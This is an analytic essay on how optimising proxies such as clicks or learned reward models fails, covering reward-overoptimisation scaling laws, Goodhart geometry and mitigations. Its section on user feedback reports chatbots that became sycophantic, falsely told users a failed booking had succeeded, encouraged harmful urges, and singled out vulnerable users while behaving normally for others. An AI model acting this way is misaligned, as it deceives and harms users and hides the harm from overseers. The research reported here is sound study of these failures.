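An app that ranks videos by viewing time ignores the effect on users' sleep, because sleep isn't part of the score. More generally, an optimiser sacrifices whatever its objective omits when doing so raises the score. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, omitted attributes collapsed if the system could trade them for attributes in its objective, but otherwise survived.

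Optimising a proxy causes problems outside feeds too. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) describes researchers who looked for the entries in medical records that best predicted a stroke, and found that accidental injuries and colonoscopies were strong predictors. Because the records showed who had been diagnosed with a stroke rather than who had had one, the model was largely identifying people who use a lot of health care.

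Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, still tend to use feeds as their everyday example. Nearly everyone has used a feed and knows that a click can waste time, and companies have been optimising the proxy for years. But a familiar example can make weak evidence look convincing. Thomas reports that in one week of 2019, among 84,695 YouTube videos, a Russia Today video about the Mueller report stood out for the number of channels that led to it. She takes this as strong evidence that the broadcaster had gamed the system, although great public interest in the Mueller report could also have contributed.

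Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks does best by changing people's preferences to make them more predictable, and that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. He supports this mainly by reasoning about what would raise clicks.

A predictable user isn't necessarily a profitable one, since someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment, people with extreme views were more willing than others to like or share what they clicked on. But they said they would do so only about half the time, which if anything makes their behaviour harder to predict. In simulations, a system can learn to shift users' tastes when researchers write a rule under which doing so increases its reward. Real YouTube users didn't, on average, watch more radical content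 over time. Russell has identified a plausible incentive, but this evidence doesn't show that commercial feeds have made their users more predictable.

### Reward that rises and then falls

The clearest measurements of overoptimisation come from language models, the systems behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they would prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, much as predicted survey answers are at YouTube.

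Checking thousands of answers with real people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

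They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, the researchers measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward R:

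best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and gives the reward in standard deviations of the gold score.

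| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers, and choosing from more than about 150 makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000. It held, which makes it much more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

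Proxy reward models that were larger or trained on more data led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the initial model.

Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because with such noise the gold reward would keep rising, as quality did in the invented catalogue before bait was added. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers that are too long.

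The experiment treated the gold model as right by definition, so it leaves out the error people sometimes make of preferring an answer that only looks good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this. The omission matters for feeds, where the main problem is that a correctly recorded click can be poor evidence of value.

### What later experiments added

The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. They used models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries against human ones. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved further from the original model. Many of the models allowed to move furthest performed best after training on only a quarter of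 the data. The largest model showed little or no decline under one of the three methods.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did a simple quadratic in d. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact equation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

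√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, the data can't support any further gain. Ten times as much data therefore raises the useful limit on K by only about 2.3. If every comparison is relevant to every question, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical ceiling on the gain by about 37%.

They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The predicted curve explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M without the square root fit about as well, so those results mainly confirm that returns diminish steeply.

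In these experiments every label came from the true objective, so more labels made the proxy more accurate. A platform that collects more survey answers should see a similar, slowly growing benefit. More clicks won't have this effect, because clicks measure something other than the true objective.

### Why the path turns

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why optimising a proxy can at first raise the true reward and then lower it. The paper describes a system's behaviour by how often the system takes each action in each situation. All the achievable combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and every reward corresponds to a direction in that space. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, moving towards the proxy at first improves both. When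 the system reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

A hypothetical video app has 3 hours of good videos and 8 hours of bait to recommend. Its score is the total hours watched, but each good hour adds 2 to the value the viewer gets, and each hour of bait subtracts 1. The score rises fastest when the app adds equal amounts of both.

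| Stage | Good hours | Bait hours | Score | Value to viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good videos run out | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Score at its maximum | 3 | 8 | 11 | −2 |

The score and the goal haven't changed, but once the good videos run out, only bait can raise the score.

Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop. The designer first sets an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Optimisation stops when

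rise in proxy / distance moved < sin θ × the proxy's steepest possible rise per unit of distance

In the example, the angle is about 72 degrees and the steepest rise is √2, or 1.41, so the threshold is 1.34. The score rises at a rate of 1.41 until the good videos run out and then at a rate of 1, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops at the right moment.

The rule has to be safe for every true reward within the angle θ, so it often stops too soon. Suppose an hour of the second kind of video were worth half as much as the score assumed, instead of being harmful. The viewer could then have gained 10 by the end, but stopping early would leave them with 7.5.

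The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 simulated runs on small problems, such as finding a way across a grid. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of problem. It also loses its guarantee if the designer sets θ too low, and there is no obvious way to measure the angle between clicks and quality.

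### From thumbs-up to flattery

Chatbots, like feeds, can learn from their users' reactions. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

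OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and in some cases the chatbot's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

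OpenAI's decision to release the update resembles the decisions that shaped feeds. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went by the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such concerns even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement, quoted on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

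A thumbs-up is closer to a survey answer than to a click, because the person is deliberately rating the response. The episode therefore suggests that asking people for their opinion doesn't make a signal safe to optimise, particularly if they answer before they can see the effects of the advice.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small safety-trained chatbot on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described harmful urges, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because doing so earned high ratings.

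Harmful advice persisted even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it. The chatbot learned to recognise these vulnerable users from their background information and treated the others properly. This is easy to miss, because someone reading 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often showed no increase.

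The attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the chatbot then stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues simulated users with language models and chose settings where they expected trouble, so the results show what such training can produce but not how often it does. They also point out that developers train recommender systems in much the same way, on data from deployment or from simulated users.

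*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from people who had often had very long exchanges with chatbots. The rest of a conversation was more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and over 50% longer after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed may have prompted such messages. But if companies rewarded assistants for longer conversations, the assistants could still learn from these correlations.

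Knowing that a chatbot may flatter them may not be enough to protect users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence and suspects that the chatbot may be sycophantic. This user is much less likely than a trusting one to spiral into a false belief, but still can. Extreme flattery is easier to detect, so moderate flattery may do more harm to a suspicious user.

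Retention might not reveal the problem either. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a study by Cheng and colleagues in which a chatbot that fully affirmed people's opinions made them less willing to repair their relationships with others and more trusting of the chatbot. The paper also describes a four-week randomised study by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned type of chatbot use had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but loneliness may have led them to use it more.

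### Limiting the pressure

A common precaution is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the language model moves away from a baseline, usually its state before the training. The training then maximises

predicted reward − λ × KL divergence

where a larger λ keeps the model closer to the baseline. The penalty also discourages changes that would have been improvements. Gao and colleagues found that in their experiment it worked no better than stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

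The penalty is also an average across users, so it can stay low even when a small group is harmed. Suppose a chatbot's answers stay the same for 98% of users but change drastically for the other 2%, with a divergence of 5. The average divergence is only 0.1, far less than the 1.4 that comes from picking the best of ten answers.

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the options that a trusted baseline would produce, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. No kind of option can then become more than 1/q times as common as it was in the baseline.

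In the invented catalogue, where ten of the 1,000 items were bait, picking at random from the top tenth by click score gives an average quality of 0.9, compared with −1.2 for the ten most clickable items. Bait rises from 1% of the catalogue to 10% of the picks, the most the rule allows, so a feed of 50 picks would still include about five bait items. If the catalogue contained no bait, picking this way instead of taking the ten most clickable items would lower average quality from 1.9 to 1.2. The method also needs a baseline that is already acceptable, which a catalogue full of spam isn't.

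Another approach is to treat the objective as uncertain. Karwowski and colleagues show how to find the behaviour that does best in the worst case, assuming the true reward lies within a given angle of the proxy. In effect, the system is penalised for any change that the proxy doesn't reward, and the penalty grows with the uncertainty. Like their stopping rule, this method misses opportunities when the proxy is fairly good, because it prepares for the worst.

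Russell prefers a machine designed to treat what people want as uncertain and to learn it from them as it goes. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of a simple form of this, in which developers collect fresh comparisons and train a new reward model several times during optimisation. Splitting the optimisation into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold reward, if the curve keeps its shape in every round. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. Each round takes more of people's time, and the new answers help only if people can judge what they are rating. They could not do so in the booking task, so fresh ratings would have rewarded the lie again.

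### Where the comparison with feeds fails

Most feeds rank posts by predicting immediate reactions. They don't plan a series of recommendations to change someone's tastes, so the user tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated is a poor description of how they ordinarily work. Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward fell less when a system gave little weight to later rewards, but the relationship was very weak. Short-sighted ranking can still fill a screen with bait, and a company that chooses rankings by A/B test can select for long-term effects that no ranking model planned.

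A feed chooses from what people and their software have posted, and creators do much of the gaming deliberately and would look for weaknesses in almost any ranking. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot itself produced the deception, with no dishonest author involved. A language model can also generate answers unlike anything in its training data, so experience with feeds may understate the weaknesses a more capable optimiser could find in its proxy.

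People also choose the metric and can replace it, as X and Facebook have done, whereas most of the theory assumes a fixed proxy. How much this helps depends on how quickly the harm becomes visible and whether the company cares about it. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days because the fault showed up in ordinary conversations, while Facebook took about three years to stop giving points for angry reactions.

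Nobody has a true measure of a feed's quality. Gao and colleagues could plot true reward at every level of optimisation because they had defined it themselves. The audits of Twitter and Facebook compare a few rankings at a time, using ratings from a few hundred or a few thousand people. They can show that one feed is better than another by some standard, but not where a commercial feed lies on such a curve, or whether it has passed the peak, after which further optimisation lowers quality.
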